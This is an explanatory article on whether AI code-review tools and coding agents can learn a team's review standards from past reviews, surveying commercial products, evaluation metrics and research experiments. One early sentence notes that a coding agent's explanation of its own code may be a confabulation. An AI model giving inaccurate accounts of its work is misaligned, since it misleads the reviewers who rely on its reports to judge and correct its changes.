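# Can AI coding agents learn a team's review standards from a reviewer's past code reviews?

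## What review standards are and what past reviews record

In code review, a programmer other than the author reads a code change before it is merged. Reviewers look for mistakes and check the change against expectations the team has built up over time, such as which libraries to use, how to name things, and when a change needs a test. These expectations are the team's review standards. Teams often document only some of them, and the rest are recorded mainly in old review comments.

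AI systems now write and review a good deal of code, so it matters whether a model can learn a team's standards from past review comments and apply them to a new change. A model that can do this may still be unable to predict what one particular reviewer would ask for, which is a narrower question. The growing volume of code changes makes the need practical. According to Engineering Enablement's *What are code reviews even for*, a newsletter article on developer productivity, monthly changes per developer at Meta rose 51% in a year. AI agents produced more than 80% of that growth, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

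### From diff to merge

A team keeps its code in a repository, a shared store of files and their history. To change the code, a programmer edits a copy and opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others can review before it is merged into the shared version. The reviewer mostly looks at the diff, which shows the lines added and removed. GitHub's *Pull request reviews* explains that reviewers can comment on specific lines and submit their review as a plain comment, an approval, or a request for changes. A comment on a place in the diff and any replies form a review thread. The programmer revises the code or argues back, sometimes over several rounds, until the reviewer approves and the programmer merges the change.

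A single approval can cover several judgments. Google separates three of them: a peer confirms that the code is correct and comprehensible, an owner of that part of the codebase agrees that the code belongs there, and someone with a qualification in the programming language confirms that it follows the language's style and best practices. One person usually does all three, and the approval does not record how much attention each one got.

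The author of a code change, its reviewer, or both may now be AI systems. A coding agent reads a repository, edits files and runs tools to complete a programming task, so it can author a pull request. A reviewer model is a language model, alone or inside an agent, that comments on a change. Human authors can explain in the thread why they wrote something, but *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) points out that an agent's explanation may be a confabulation. Threads with agents in them are therefore weaker evidence of what anyone intended.

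### Three layers of standard

Some standards hold nearly everywhere. Reviewers on almost any team would object to this piece of Python:

```python
try:
    save(order)
except Exception:
    pass
```

If saving fails, the program continues without reporting an error, and the order is lost. A model that has seen plenty of public code doesn't need a team's review history to flag this.

Other standards belong to a project. This line is ordinary C++:

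```cpp
if (!user) throw std::runtime_error("unknown user");
```

Schwartz explains in *Style Guides and Rules* that Google's C++ guide disallows exceptions, the language feature behind `throw`, although programmers elsewhere use them widely. Someone who didn't know the project couldn't tell that a line containing `throw` breaks a rule. Google has put this rule in writing, but on many teams a newcomer would learn such a rule from a reviewer.

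Then there are preferences. At the end of a function, these two fragments do the same thing:

```python
if user is not None:
    send_invoice(user)
```

```python
if user is None:
    return
send_invoice(user)
```

Some reviewers prefer code that handles unusual cases first, while others find that fussy. Google tells its reviewers not to propose alternatives based on personal opinion. The *Reviewer guide*, an internal handbook at the software company ChainSafe, asks reviewers to put "nit:" in front of comments that the author may ignore. It also ranks the style guide as the highest authority, followed by the existing code and then the author's preference, and leaves the reviewer's preference out of the ranking.

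Review comments include reviewers' personal preferences, and not every reviewer labels them. These preferences are noise for a system meant to learn a team's standards, but they are a large part of what a system imitating one reviewer should learn.

A senior reviewer's habit can become a convention if colleagues give in often enough, and a convention may apply to only a small part of the code. Schwartz describes an order of precedence in which a file's norms come first, followed by those of the team, the project and the whole codebase. *Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (2014) reports that 18% of the review threads it examined at Microsoft concerned conventions.

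### One comment, several rules

Take an invented case. A shop's software has a component, the orders service, that asks a separate billing system for invoices over the network. Such calls sometimes fail for a moment, so the author adds a loop that tries three times:

```diff
 # orders/billing_client.py
 def fetch_invoice(invoice_id):
-    return http.get(f"/invoices/{invoice_id}", timeout=5)
+    for attempt in range(3):
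+        try:
+            return http.get(f"/invoices/{invoice_id}", timeout=5)
+        except Timeout:
+            time.sleep(1)
```

The reviewer writes, beside the loop, "use our retry helper here". The codebase already has a function, `with_retries`, that repeats a failed call and reports an error if every attempt fails. The author swaps it in, replies "Done", and gets an approval. A model that reads this thread a year later could take any of these rules from it:

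- In `billing_client.py`, requests go through the helper, perhaps because the billing system is unreliable.
- In the orders service, all requests to other systems go through the helper.
- Everywhere in the codebase, all network calls go through the helper.

All three rules lead to the same advice on this diff but not on the next one. If the next diff has the shipping service call a courier, only the widest rule applies.

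Besides its scope, the comment leaves open whether every call should be retried. The author had already decided to retry, so the reviewer may have meant "if you retry, use the helper" rather than "retry every call". A model that wrongly learns the second rule will flag every request that doesn't retry. The reviewer's motive is also uncertain, because the same five words fit three possibilities. Because of a bug in the loop, the function ends after three timeouts without returning an invoice or reporting an error. The reviewer may have noticed this and suggested the helper as a convenient fix, which would be applying general good practice. Or the reviewer may have wanted all retries in one place, which is a project convention, or may simply dislike hand-written loops.

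The comment also doesn't mention exceptions, though a competent engineer could name several. Repeating a request to charge a card may charge the customer twice. Retrying a request for an invoice that doesn't exist won't help. If the network library already tries three times, adding a helper that also tries three times results in nine attempts. A test of what happens when billing is down may need the call to fail without retries. A written guide can state such exceptions. Schwartz notes that Google's C++ rules forbid multiple inheritance but permit it for Windows programming, where the platform requires it.

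Further comments would narrow the rule down. If the reviewer makes the same remark in the shipping service, the rule isn't limited to a single file. If a reviewer asks for the helper on a plain call with no loop around it, the rule is to add retries, not just to use the helper where code already retries. The same remark from a second reviewer suggests a convention more than a preference. The most useful comment might be one asking an author to remove the helper from the card-charging code, because it shows a limit to the rule that no number of agreeing examples would reveal.

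A reviewer's stated reason can show which code a request covers and whether the request is part of a transition. For example, Widyasari, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Explanations*, reproduce a thread from Chromium, the open-source browser project, in which the reviewer asks for a different data type and adds that "libchrome is migrating from this usage". Reviewers often give no reason, though. Widyasari and colleagues labelled 793 comments by hand, from eight projects including Android and Go, and found that 42% made a suggestion without explaining it. *Understanding Code Smell Detection via Code Review* (2021) found that in OpenStack, a large open-source cloud project, more than half of the reviewers who flagged a "code smell", a sign of poor design, gave no further explanation.

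Sometimes a reviewer gives the full reason for a request only after the code's author questions it. In another Chromium thread, a reviewer asked for a variable declaration "so that TS knows about it" (TypeScript, a programming language). When the author questioned this, the reviewer cited the project's rule of always declaring such variables. A model trained only on opening comments would miss the rule.

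### What the record leaves out

If ten later changes add plain network calls and no reviewer comments, that counts against the broadest retry rule only if someone read those lines with the rule in mind. A file without comments may be correct, but Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, note that the reviewer may also have inspected it silently, overlooked it, or been tired by then. Of the 939,011 merged pull requests they collected from 182 open-source projects, only 43.26% had a reviewer. In changes to several files, each extra file cut the odds that any given file drew a comment by about 8.7%. Because this effect compounds, they estimate that the odds in a ten-file change are roughly half those in a two-file change.

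A file's position in the list of changed files also affects whether reviewers find its defects. *First Come First Served* (2022) describes an experiment in which 34 participants found a planted defect when its file came first and only 18 found it when the file came last. Reviewers also sometimes approve a change without examining it properly. Programmers call this an "LGTM review", after the approval comment "looks good to me", and *What Could Possibly Go Wrong* (2024) lists it among the undesirable patterns of team development.

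Some standards leave no trace in review comments because breaches are caught before review. Authors fix many of them before anyone else sees the code, and automatic checkers catch others. Google runs such checks before a change reaches its reviewer. Reviewers comment often on contested conventions but may never mention one that everybody follows.

Review records also miss conversations held outside the review tool. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) reports that reviewers often go to the issue tracker or team chat to find out why a change exists, and *Interpersonal Conflicts During Code Review* (2022) cites research at Microsoft in which authors and reviewers also talked face to face. In *Code reviews a success story* (2023), an engineer recalls that colleagues sometimes pushed back on review comments because the engineer had misunderstood the change or was just wrong. Those disputes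 often moved to one-to-one conversations, so the review thread still contains the mistaken comment but may not include the correction.

Even inside the tool, a closed thread does not mean that the author complied. Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs describe in *Critique* how an author at Google can settle a comment by changing the code or by replying. If the author in the retry example had answered "the library already retries" and the reviewer had written "fine, leave it", the original comment would read the same, but the thread as a whole would record an exception to the rule. So a dataset that keeps the comments but drops the replies and final code will include demands that the team rejected. Even a complete thread records one reviewer's decision, which a colleague might not have made. Reviewers can also dismiss their own approval if the pull request changes significantly, according to GitHub's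 *Approving a pull request with required reviews*.

### Four uses of the record and two ways to score them

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further, in this case on past changes and their review comments. *Automating Code Review* (Tufano and Bavota, 2025) surveys 119 papers, and many of the systems in them learned to comment from such data. Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged and adds similar past changes or comments to the model's input. A learned rule is a written instruction that a model derives from past reviews or from feedback on its own comments. Cursor's *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support* describes a commercial reviewer model that builds such rules from reactions, replies and human reviewers' comments. A reviewer profile is a written summary, added to the model's prompt, of what one named person tends to raise.

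Learned rules, retrieval and fine-tuning differ in when a comment such as "use our retry helper here" is interpreted. A learned rule writes down one interpretation, so a person can see if it is too broad and fix it. The team can then copy the rule into an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which a coding agent reads before it works. With retrieval, the model interprets the old comment again for each new change. Fine-tuning stores the interpretation in the model's weights, where nobody can read it.

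Researchers often score a model's review comments by agreement with held-out human comments. They show the model the diff from a past change, hide the real review comment, and measure how closely the model's comment matches it, either in wording or in the point it raises. This can penalize valid comments, because the hidden comment usually raises one issue and a diff can easily contain more. *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026) examined 100 human comments and found that 97% centred on a single issue. If the hidden comment raised a different issue, a model that wrote "this returns nothing after three timeouts" about the retry loop would be right but would score as a miss. A sound comment on a file that no human had read would also score as a miss.

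A model's comment may match the reviewer's because the model followed general good practice, so a match doesn't prove that it learned the team's standards. One match also can't show which of the three retry rules the model would apply next. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends scoring against several reference answers, which would help give credit to valid comments that differ from the recorded one. *Code Review is a Conversation* (2026) raises the more basic objection that this kind of scoring treats review as producing comments, when much of its value lies in questions, negotiation and the knowledge that people pass on.

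Companies tend to prefer the resolution rate, the share of a tool's comments that lead to a corresponding code change. Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, gives a launch figure of 52% for Cursor's tool and too quickly treats the remaining comments as false positives. An unresolved comment may be correct but inconvenient to act on. Atlassian's *What is Rovo Dev Code Reviews?* reports that developers were less likely to resolve its tool's design comments in the same pull request, since these often need broader changes or more discussion. A resolved comment isn't necessarily correct either, because a developer may comply when that is faster than arguing.

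The resolution rate also ignores everything the tool failed to mention. A reviewer model that flags two typos and misses the retry loop scores 100% if the author fixes the typos. Authors also fix general bugs as readily as breaches of local convention, so a high rate does not show that the model learned anything from the team's past reviews. Showing that requires running the same tool with and without the review history. The rate is even less useful for judging whether a model has learned one person's standards, because the author's fix doesn't show whether that reviewer would have raised the point. Held-out comments by that reviewer can at least test this, though they have the same single-answer problem.

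## What current review tools learn from and what they are told

Commercial reviewer models get a team's standards mainly from rules that people write, rules that the tools derive from old review threads, and developers' responses to the tools' comments. Many products combine these methods, so a team may be running rules that nobody on the team has read alongside those it wrote.

### Rules that people write

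The simplest method is an instruction file. According to GitHub (2026), its reviewer model, Copilot code review, reads repository files including GitHub's own `copilot-instructions.md`, the shared `AGENTS.md` and, since July 2026, `REVIEW.md`, `CLAUDE.md` and `GEMINI.md`. The last two are named after competitors' models, so a team that wrote guidance for one vendor's agent needn't rewrite it for Copilot. Since the same release, Copilot has read the instructions on the branch under review instead of those on the branch that the change will merge into. A team can therefore try out a rule before adopting it, but a pull request can also change the standards for its own review.

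Claude's Code Review, which Anthropic offers as a research preview, takes its standards from two files. `CLAUDE.md` holds project instructions for everything Claude does in the repository, and by default the reviewer posts new violations of it as nits. `REVIEW.md` holds instructions for reviews only, and a team can use it to raise the severity assigned to some violations, cap the number of nits or exempt generated code. Without such instructions, the tool concentrates on bugs that would break production and ignores formatting and missing tests, so a team that expects a test with every new API route has to write that down. Anthropic warns that a long `REVIEW.md` dilutes the rules that matter most. The `/code-review` command, which developers can run on their own machines, follows `CLAUDE.md` but doesn't read `REVIEW.md`, so it may pass a change that the hosted reviewer then flags.

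Google's reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, reads a `styleguide.md` file and adds its text to the tool's standard prompt, according to Google's *Code review style guide*. In *Gemini Code Assist brings enterprise-grade AI code reviews to GitHub*, Weitzer (2025) announced a central style guide for an organisation, to which teams can add their own. The central guide applies to the enterprise version, the only one still running on GitHub. Google shut down the consumer version in July 2026, according to *Sunset of the Consumer version of Gemini Code Assist on GitHub*.

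Large companies have also built reviewers of this kind for themselves. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices* (2024) describes AutoCommenter, which used a language model to check code against the written best practices at Google, where tens of thousands of changes go through review every day. ByteDance's reviewer, BitsAI-CR, works from 219 curated rules.

A written rule can state its scope and exceptions, so the model doesn't have to infer them from an old comment. But somebody has to know the standard and write it as a rule, and nobody has done that for standards that exist only in old comments.

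Qodo, which sells a system for managing review rules, argues in *How Qodo Builds the Wisdom to Govern, Part 2* that instruction files also age badly. It says a line in such a file has no owner, no severity and no record of when or why someone added it, and that old guidance looks just like current guidance. This is overstated, because the repository's history records who added a line and when. But the file doesn't show whether a rule has ever changed any code.

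### Rules mined from old reviews

Qodo's Rule Miner learns directly from past reviews. It indexes up to about 1,000 of a repository's most recently merged pull requests and discards most of their comments. According to Qodo, it keeps a comment only if the comment names a specific problem in the code and the pull request's author applied the suggested fix, which excludes praise, questions and nitpicks.

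Rule Miner then considers how often the same feedback recurs across pull requests and Qodo's estimate of how much of the code the reviewer "owns". It also groups comments by where they cluster in the codebase, and uses those groups to set the paths that a rule covers. The first run produces at most ten rules per repository, and later runs, every two weeks, add at most five each. Rule Miner skips rules that are too similar to existing ones. Every rule links to the pull requests it came from, so a sceptical developer can read the original threads.

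In the retry example, "use our retry helper here" would pass the first filter, since it names a specific problem and the author swapped in the helper. If reviewers repeated the remark several times in the orders service, Rule Miner would probably produce a rule for that service. That scope might be right, or it might be too narrow, because comments cluster where people have been changing code as well as where a standard applies. If nobody changed the shipping service that year, no reviewer had a reason to ask for the helper there.

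Counting only applied fixes keeps out demands that the team rejected. But it also discards threads that record exceptions, like the one in which the author answers "the library already retries". Developers can still weaken a rule once it is active, because each finding they dismiss reduces its signal, and a rule that keeps producing unwanted findings fades. But fading weakens the rule everywhere, even though the team may have wanted an exception for only one kind of call.

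Another reason exceptions are awkward in Qodo's system is that all the rules covering a file run, and a narrow rule doesn't override a broad one. Qodo chose this so that a team can't escape a company-wide security rule by writing a weaker one for its own directory. But if one rule required programmers to use the retry helper throughout the repository and another forbade retries in the card-charging code, both would apply to a change in that code. Qodo is designed to detect the contradiction and leave it to a person, who would have to narrow the broad rule by hand.

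Giving weight to ownership also risks turning personal taste into rules. A single comment can become a rule if the reviewer has strong ownership of the code. This makes sense when one engineer knows that a subsystem breaks if calls arrive out of order and has only had to mention it once. But it also removes the best check on personal taste, which is whether anyone else asks for the same thing. If an owner prefers early returns, that preference could become a rule for everyone who edits the subsystem, as long as the comment doesn't look like a nitpick.

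Qodo also uses the same history without writing rules. According to Qodo's *Understanding PR history indexing*, the tool looks up findings in past pull requests that are similar to each new finding. It treats the new finding as likely to be relevant if the team usually fixed the similar ones, and indicates that it may not need attention if developers often dismissed them. This retrieval, like the resolution rate, favours findings that are easy to act on.

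Greptile, another commercial reviewer, also reads what team members write to each other in review. Greptile's *Memory and Learning* gives the example of a team that keeps commenting "Move DB calls to service layer", from which the tool generates the rule "Controllers should not contain direct database calls". (A controller is the part of a web application that receives requests.) The rule is a reasonable reading, but the comments only specify where database calls should go, and the tool inferred that the restriction applies to controllers. A background job that calls the database directly would comply with Greptile's rule even though it breaks the reviewers' standard.

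### Feedback on the tool's own comments

Cursor's Bugbot combines old reviews with reactions to its own work. Cursor released its learned rules in April 2026, and Zhao describes the process. When a pull request merges, Bugbot looks for three signals in it:

- a thumbs-down on one of Bugbot's comments, which marks the finding as not useful;
- a reply to one of its comments, in which a developer explains what was wrong or how the suggestion could have been better;
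- a comment from a human reviewer about an issue that Bugbot missed.

Reactions and replies can only correct what Bugbot already raises. If Bugbot never flags retry loops, nobody will give it a thumbs-down about them, and it can learn about the helper only when a human reviewer mentions it. Human comments are therefore probably the most valuable of the three signals for standards specific to one team.

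Bugbot writes candidate rules from these signals. Candidates don't affect reviews at first. Bugbot keeps evaluating them against incoming pull requests and can promote one to an active rule as evidence accumulates. It can also disable an active rule that gets consistently negative responses. Zhao gives no threshold for promoting or disabling a rule.

An active rule becomes part of the instructions for later reviews. According to Cursor's documentation, *Bugbot* puts an administrator's team-wide rules first, followed by the project's own rule files, the learned rules, and rules entered by hand for the repository. If the combined text exceeds 100,000 characters, Bugbot may omit some rules. A team can add learned rules sooner by running the learning process over the repository's history. A developer can also write `@cursor remember` and a fact in any pull request, and Bugbot will store the fact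 as a learned rule.

When Zhao wrote the announcement, more than 110,000 repositories had enabled learning and Bugbot had generated more than 44,000 rules, so at most about 40% of the repositories had a rule. The number of enrolled repositories therefore greatly overstates how many teams Bugbot had learned from. Many repositories may have had little review activity, or Bugbot may require a lot of evidence before it creates a rule.

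The same announcement gives Bugbot a resolution rate of 78%, against 63% for Greptile, 49% for CodeRabbit and 47% for GitHub Copilot. Cursor looked only at public repositories and used a language model to judge whether developers had addressed each comment by the time the pull request merged. The 78% isn't evidence for learned rules, because the announcement doesn't compare repositories with and without them. Zhao also writes that until then all the improvement had come from offline experiments, in which Cursor changed Bugbot, tested whether the rate went up and shipped the change if it did. Each tool's rate comes from a different set of pull requests, which weakens the comparison between products.

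Greptile claims in its documentation that it reduces ignored comments by 80% and triples accepted suggestions, but it supplies no data for either figure. The first would be hard to interpret even with data, because Greptile stops making kinds of comment that the team keeps ignoring. This reduces ignored comments whether or not the tool has learned any new standards. Greptile compares a pull request's first and last commits to see which comments the author acted on. In its example, the tool stops commenting on missing semicolons after developers have ignored three such comments. Greptile exempts security problems and logic errors from suppression, which limits the damage if a team ignores something it shouldn't.

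CodeRabbit learns mainly from conversation. Its documentation gives an example in which the tool recommends nested try-catch blocks to handle several kinds of error in some authentication code. A developer replies that the team has found such blocks hard to debug in production and prefers to return early with specific error codes. CodeRabbit then stores a rule, which it calls a "learning", that recommends early returns "in authentication middleware". The rule has a sensible scope because the developer's reply mentioned that part of the code. CodeRabbit advises developers to give their reasons, which help the tool handle similar cases, and to reply on the specific line instead of commenting on the pull request as a whole. It also asks them to consider whether a correction is a lasting preference or a one-off, such as odd code that will disappear after a migration.

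This leaves most of the interpretation to the person who replies, and it probably produces better rules than guessing from a five-word comment would. But it depends on the team replying to the tool, so a senior engineer who reviews colleagues' code all day and never replies to CodeRabbit will contribute little to its learnings.

In November 2025, Google announced a preview of persistent memory for Gemini Code Assist, which stores a team's earlier interactions with the tool as context for later ones. The fullest account of how it works comes from a competitor, Augment Code, so it deserves some caution. Augment Code says that after a pull request merges, Gemini analyses the comment threads and updates its internal rules if a developer disagreed with a suggestion.

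Some vendors use developers' feedback to tune or evaluate their review tools. Anthropic attaches thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to each of Claude's comments, counts the reactions after the merge and uses the counts to tune the reviewer. Claude does not respond to replies to its comments. GitHub evaluates Copilot code review using reactions and checks on whether developers fixed an issue before merging. Neither company describes these reactions as a way for one team to teach the tool its own conventions. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* lists learning a team's "unwritten preferences" among its plans.

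### Facts that Copilot's agents record

Copilot has a memory, but it draws largely on the code. While an agent works on a repository, it can store a fact that seems useful for later tasks, along with citations to the lines that support it. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) gives an example in which the reviewer model reviews a pull request where an experienced developer updates a version number in the client code, the server code and the documentation. The model stores the fact that these must match. When a less experienced developer later updates only one of them, the model can flag the other two.

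Before using a stored fact, the agent checks the cited lines on the current branch. If the code contradicts the fact, it is supposed to store a corrected version. GitHub tested this by planting false facts with irrelevant or nonexistent citations, and reports that its agents consistently caught and corrected them.

The check works well for facts about existing code, but a review standard says how code should be written. Suppose a team has just decided that all retries must go through the helper, and forty hand-written retry loops remain from before the decision. An agent that checks the new standard against the code will find those loops and might "correct" the standard to allow both styles, even though the reviewers are trying to get rid of the hand-written loops.

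GitHub also ran a comparison that Cursor's figures lack, giving some developers Copilot with memory and others Copilot without it. Developers' feedback on review comments was positive 77% of the time with memory and 75% without. The effect was larger for Copilot's coding agent, where 90% of pull requests were merged with memory and 83% without. GitHub describes both differences as highly statistically significant. In a separate test on past pull requests, memory raised the reviewer's precision (the share of its comments that were right) by 3% and its recall (the share of known issues it found) by 4%. GitHub made this test harder by filling the memory with extra facts from abandoned branches.

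These results are good evidence that remembering facts about a repository helps a little in reviewing code and rather more in writing it. But they are weak evidence about learning from reviewers, because GitHub didn't distinguish between facts taken from reviewers' comments and facts an agent worked out from the code.

### Who approves a rule and how it goes away

The products differ most in how much control people have over what the tool has learned. The table shows the main arrangements as of late 2026.

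| Tool | Input | Approval | Scope | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugbot learned rules | Reactions, replies, human review comments, past pull requests | Automatic promotion | A repository, or chosen paths in it | Bugbot disables it, or a person edits or deletes it |
| Qodo Rule Miner | Past review comments whose fix the author applied | Automatic for newer customers, an administrator for older ones, unless they change the setting | Paths where the comments cluster | Weakens as developers dismiss its findings |
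| CodeRabbit learnings | Mainly replies to the tool | None by default, or an optional waiting period | One repository if it is public, the whole organisation if private, by default | An administrator deletes it, or any user asks the tool to |
| Copilot Memory | Facts that agents notice while working | Mostly automatic, with a check against the code before use | A repository | The owner deletes it, or it expires after 28 days without use |
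| Gemini memory | Earlier interactions with the tool | No setting for it in the configuration file | A group of repositories | A switch turns memory off for a repository |
| Claude's Code Review | `CLAUDE.md` and `REVIEW.md` | Whoever approves changes to the files | A repository, or a directory with its own `CLAUDE.md` | Someone edits the file |

Qodo's documentation is inconsistent about whether an administrator must approve suggested rules. On its page about pending rules, Qodo says an administrator must approve every suggested rule before the tool enforces it. But on its Rule Miner page, Qodo says generated rules activate automatically for organisations that joined since 1 September 2026.

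CodeRabbit lets an organisation hold new learnings from chat for one to thirty days so that an administrator can check them. If nobody does, the tool approves them when the time is up. CodeRabbit also automatically limits a learning from an open pull request to that pull request until it merges, which keeps ideas from abandoned work out of other reviews.

Some of Cursor's customers want more control over the rules Bugbot learns. In *API or Git-based workflow to promote Bugbot learned rules into repository rules*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user explains that their team keeps its rules in the repository, where colleagues review every change. Bugbot's learned rules are stored only in Cursor's dashboard and may duplicate or contradict the team's own. The user asks for a mode in which Bugbot proposes each rule as a pull request and a person approves it. CodeRabbit has a similar feature, which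 lets an administrator select learnings and have the tool open a pull request that adds them to a private repository as a document.

Learnings can also be applied too broadly. For private repositories, CodeRabbit applies all of an organisation's learnings to every review unless someone changes the setting. CodeRabbit warns that a preference about errors in Python could then influence reviews of a web interface written in React, a JavaScript library. An organisation with varied projects would do better with the narrower setting.

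The tools also handle outdated rules differently. GitHub deletes any stored fact that goes unused for 28 days. This clears out clutter, but it could also remove a fact about something that happens twice a year, such as a major database upgrade. Repository administrators can also switch memory off for a repository, but this leaves the existing facts in storage, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026). CodeRabbit recommends reviewing the learnings every quarter.

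Qodo counts how often developers merge a pull request with a rule violation still open. If this happens a lot, the team may no longer believe in the rule, or may agree with it but never have time to comply. People can't tell from the count which explanation is right, but they can use it to decide which rules to discuss.

### Whether any product learns from one named reviewer

None of these products documents a way to learn what a particular reviewer would ask for. Copilot's memory includes personal preferences as well as facts about repositories, but those preferences concern how a user likes to work with Copilot, and GitHub states that code review doesn't apply them.

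CodeRabbit records which user each learning came from, and a team can filter the list by user. The filtered list would show what a colleague had told the tool, which isn't the same as what that colleague looks for in other people's code. Qodo's ownership weighting uses the reviewer's identity, and if one engineer reviews nearly everything in a subsystem, the rules mined for it will mostly be that engineer's. But Qodo enforces them as the organisation's standards and doesn't try to predict which violations the engineer would let pass, or what they would say about code elsewhere.

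This is a sensible choice for a company selling to teams, since most teams want consistent reviews more than reviews that imitate a particular colleague. But engineers who want a profile of one reviewer have to build it themselves.

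## Training and retrieval experiments scored against real review comments

In most research on learning from past reviews, researchers train a model on pairs of code changes and review comments, or put a few pairs in its prompt, then score it against the comments in held-out pairs.

The meaning of a good score depends on which pairs of code changes and review comments an experiment holds out for testing. If the test changes come from projects that don't appear in the training data, the model has never seen those teams' conventions, so a good score reflects general reviewing skill. If they come from the same projects, the model may have learned local standards, but the dates also matter. A model trained on comments from June and tested on a change from the previous March has learned from comments that a tool in real use could not have seen when reviewing that change.

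Two automatic scores are common. Exact match is the share of generated comments that are identical to the human ones. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, scores generated comments from 0 to 100 based on the sequences of one to four words they have in common with the human ones. Some researchers also read a sample, often 100 comments, and judge whether the model made the reviewer's point in different words.

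The two main datasets date from 2022. One pairs Java functions with review comments, and the other, built for the CodeReviewer model, covers diffs in nine programming languages. Systems at the time were either small language models fine-tuned on such pairs or search programs that reused old comments. One search program, CommentFinder, copied the comment from the most similar past code word for word. Hong and Baik (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Code Review Comment Generation*, recount that it produced 32% more exact matches than an early fine-tuned model and ran 49 times as fast. If copying old comments could outperform them, the fine-tuned models of the time can't have learned much about judging code.

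### Giving experienced reviewers more weight

Training for these early models gave newcomers' and maintainers' comments equal weight. In *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation*, Lin, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2024) tried to account for reviewers' experience when training on 141,259 comments from the CodeReviewer data. They first checked whether experience makes a difference by comparing 88 comments from very experienced reviewers with 88 from people with almost no history in the project. The experienced reviewers gave reasons more often, by 34 percentage points, and raised more problems with how the code worked.

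Their method measures experience by two shares. Authoring ownership is the share of earlier commits (saved changes) that the reviewer wrote. Reviewing ownership is the share of earlier closed pull requests on which the reviewer commented. Lin and colleagues calculate both as they stood when the reviewer made the comment, and they do so at three levels: the whole repository, the top-level directory, and the folder that holds the file. They then multiply the usual training loss by a weight, ω:

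```
L = ω · Σ −log P(w_t | c, w_<t)
```

Here c is the code change, w_t is the next word of the reviewer's comment (strictly a token, which may be part of a word), w_<t is the words before it, and P is the probability the model gives to w_t. A word with a low probability adds a lot to the sum. Training adjusts the model to reduce L, so a comment with a larger ω has more effect on the model. The weight ω is e^(1+a), e^(1+r), e^(1+(a+r)/2) or e^(1+max(a,r)), where a is authoring ownership and r is reviewing ownership. Using each of the four formulas at each of three levels gives 12 models.

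Two comments from the data show the effect of this weighting. One reviewer, who had written 33% of the commits to a folder, warned that a null value would crash the program. Another, who had written none of the commits to theirs, thought a full stop would look better than a semicolon in a message. With folder-level authoring ownership, the first comment gets a weight of e^1.33, or about 3.78, and the second gets e^1, or about 2.72. If both comments are equally hard for the model to predict, the crash warning adds 39% more to the training loss than the punctuation remark. The first reviewer had written only 1% of the commits in the whole repository, so with repository-level ownership the difference shrinks to 1%. A reviewer who had written every commit would get only 2.72 times the weight of one who had written none.

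Lin and colleagues compared the 12 models with CodeReviewer trained in the ordinary way on the same comments. All figures below except BLEU are counts out of the same 100 test changes.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Best of the 12 models | Folder-level authoring model | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, full test set | 7.27 | 7.60 | 7.46 | |
| Makes the human reviewer's point | 20 | 23 | 19 | |
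| Applies to the change at all | 42 | 54 | 53 | |
| Suggests a solution | 27 | 42 | 42 | 87 |
| Gives a reason | 8 | 18 | 15 | 68 |
| Raises a functional problem | 7 | 16 | 13 | 35 |

The paper's headline gains, such as 29% more applicable comments and 129% more functional problems, come from the "best" column, where four different models supply the last four figures. Choosing the best model separately for each measure makes the method look better than it is. The rise in applicable comments from 42 to 54 is significant under the one-tailed test that Lin and colleagues used, but would not be under a two-tailed test. The folder-level authoring model is a fairer guide because it does well on nearly every measure, and its gain in suggestions is substantial.

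The weighted models wrote more useful comments, but these were hardly any closer to what the human reviewer had said. Lin and colleagues had expected this, since they were steering the model towards experienced reviewers and the test comments came from reviewers of all experience levels. The test projects were separate from the training projects, so none of the gain in usefulness can come from learning a team's conventions.

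The method also doesn't model individual reviewers. It uses a reviewer's identity only to calculate a weight for their comments, and the model is trained on just the code and the comments. Suppose two maintainers each own a third of their folders, and one insists on early returns while the other objects to them. Their comments get the same weight, and the model learns some mixture of the two views. Users can't then ask it for just one maintainer's opinion.

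A team may not be able to avoid this problem by training only on its own history. Lin and colleagues warn that a single project often has too few comments from experienced reviewers, and they recommend adding data from similar mature projects. That would probably improve the comments, but the model would also learn other teams' habits.

### Looking up past comments

Retrieval needs less data from any one team, because a single relevant comment may be enough. Hong and Baik built RAG-Reviewer on the older Java dataset, with 134,239 training pairs. An encoder turns every function in the training set into a list of numbers, so that similar code gets similar numbers. For a new function, the system finds the nearest past functions and adds them and their review comments to the input of a small language model. The model, fine-tuned on inputs of this form, then writes a comment on the new function.

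One of their examples looks just like a project convention. A function returns a type called `ReadOnlyArrayInterface`, and the reviewer asks for `ReadOnlyArray` instead, adding that the interface type is internal. The search finds a nearly identical function whose reviewer had written "It should return ReadOnlyDictionary not ReadOnlyDictionaryInterface", with the same remark about internal types, so a model given that comment only has to change the type name.

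But the two comments are so alike that one reviewer probably wrote them in the same sitting. A tool reviewing that pull request for the first time wouldn't have had either. Hong and Baik search the entire training set, not just one project, and they report the sizes of the training and test sets but no cut-off date. Some of the benefit may therefore come from comments that wouldn't have existed at the time of the review.

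Language models given retrieved examples did only slightly better than plain copying. For CodeT5, one of the five models tested, retrieval raised exact matches with the reviewer's comment from 1.39% to 2.90%, while CommentFinder, which copies past comments, reached 2.80%. Most of the improvement came from the first retrieved example. In a sample of 100 comments from the best retrieval version, 41 made the reviewer's point, compared with 34 for CommentFinder. Another 50 of the retrieval version's comments were wrong.

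Retrieval did help with rare words. The models correctly produced up to 24% more of the words that appear at most 100 times in the training comments. This matters for local standards because the names of a team's own functions, such as `with_retries`, are almost always rare words, and a model can't recommend a function whose name it hasn't been shown.

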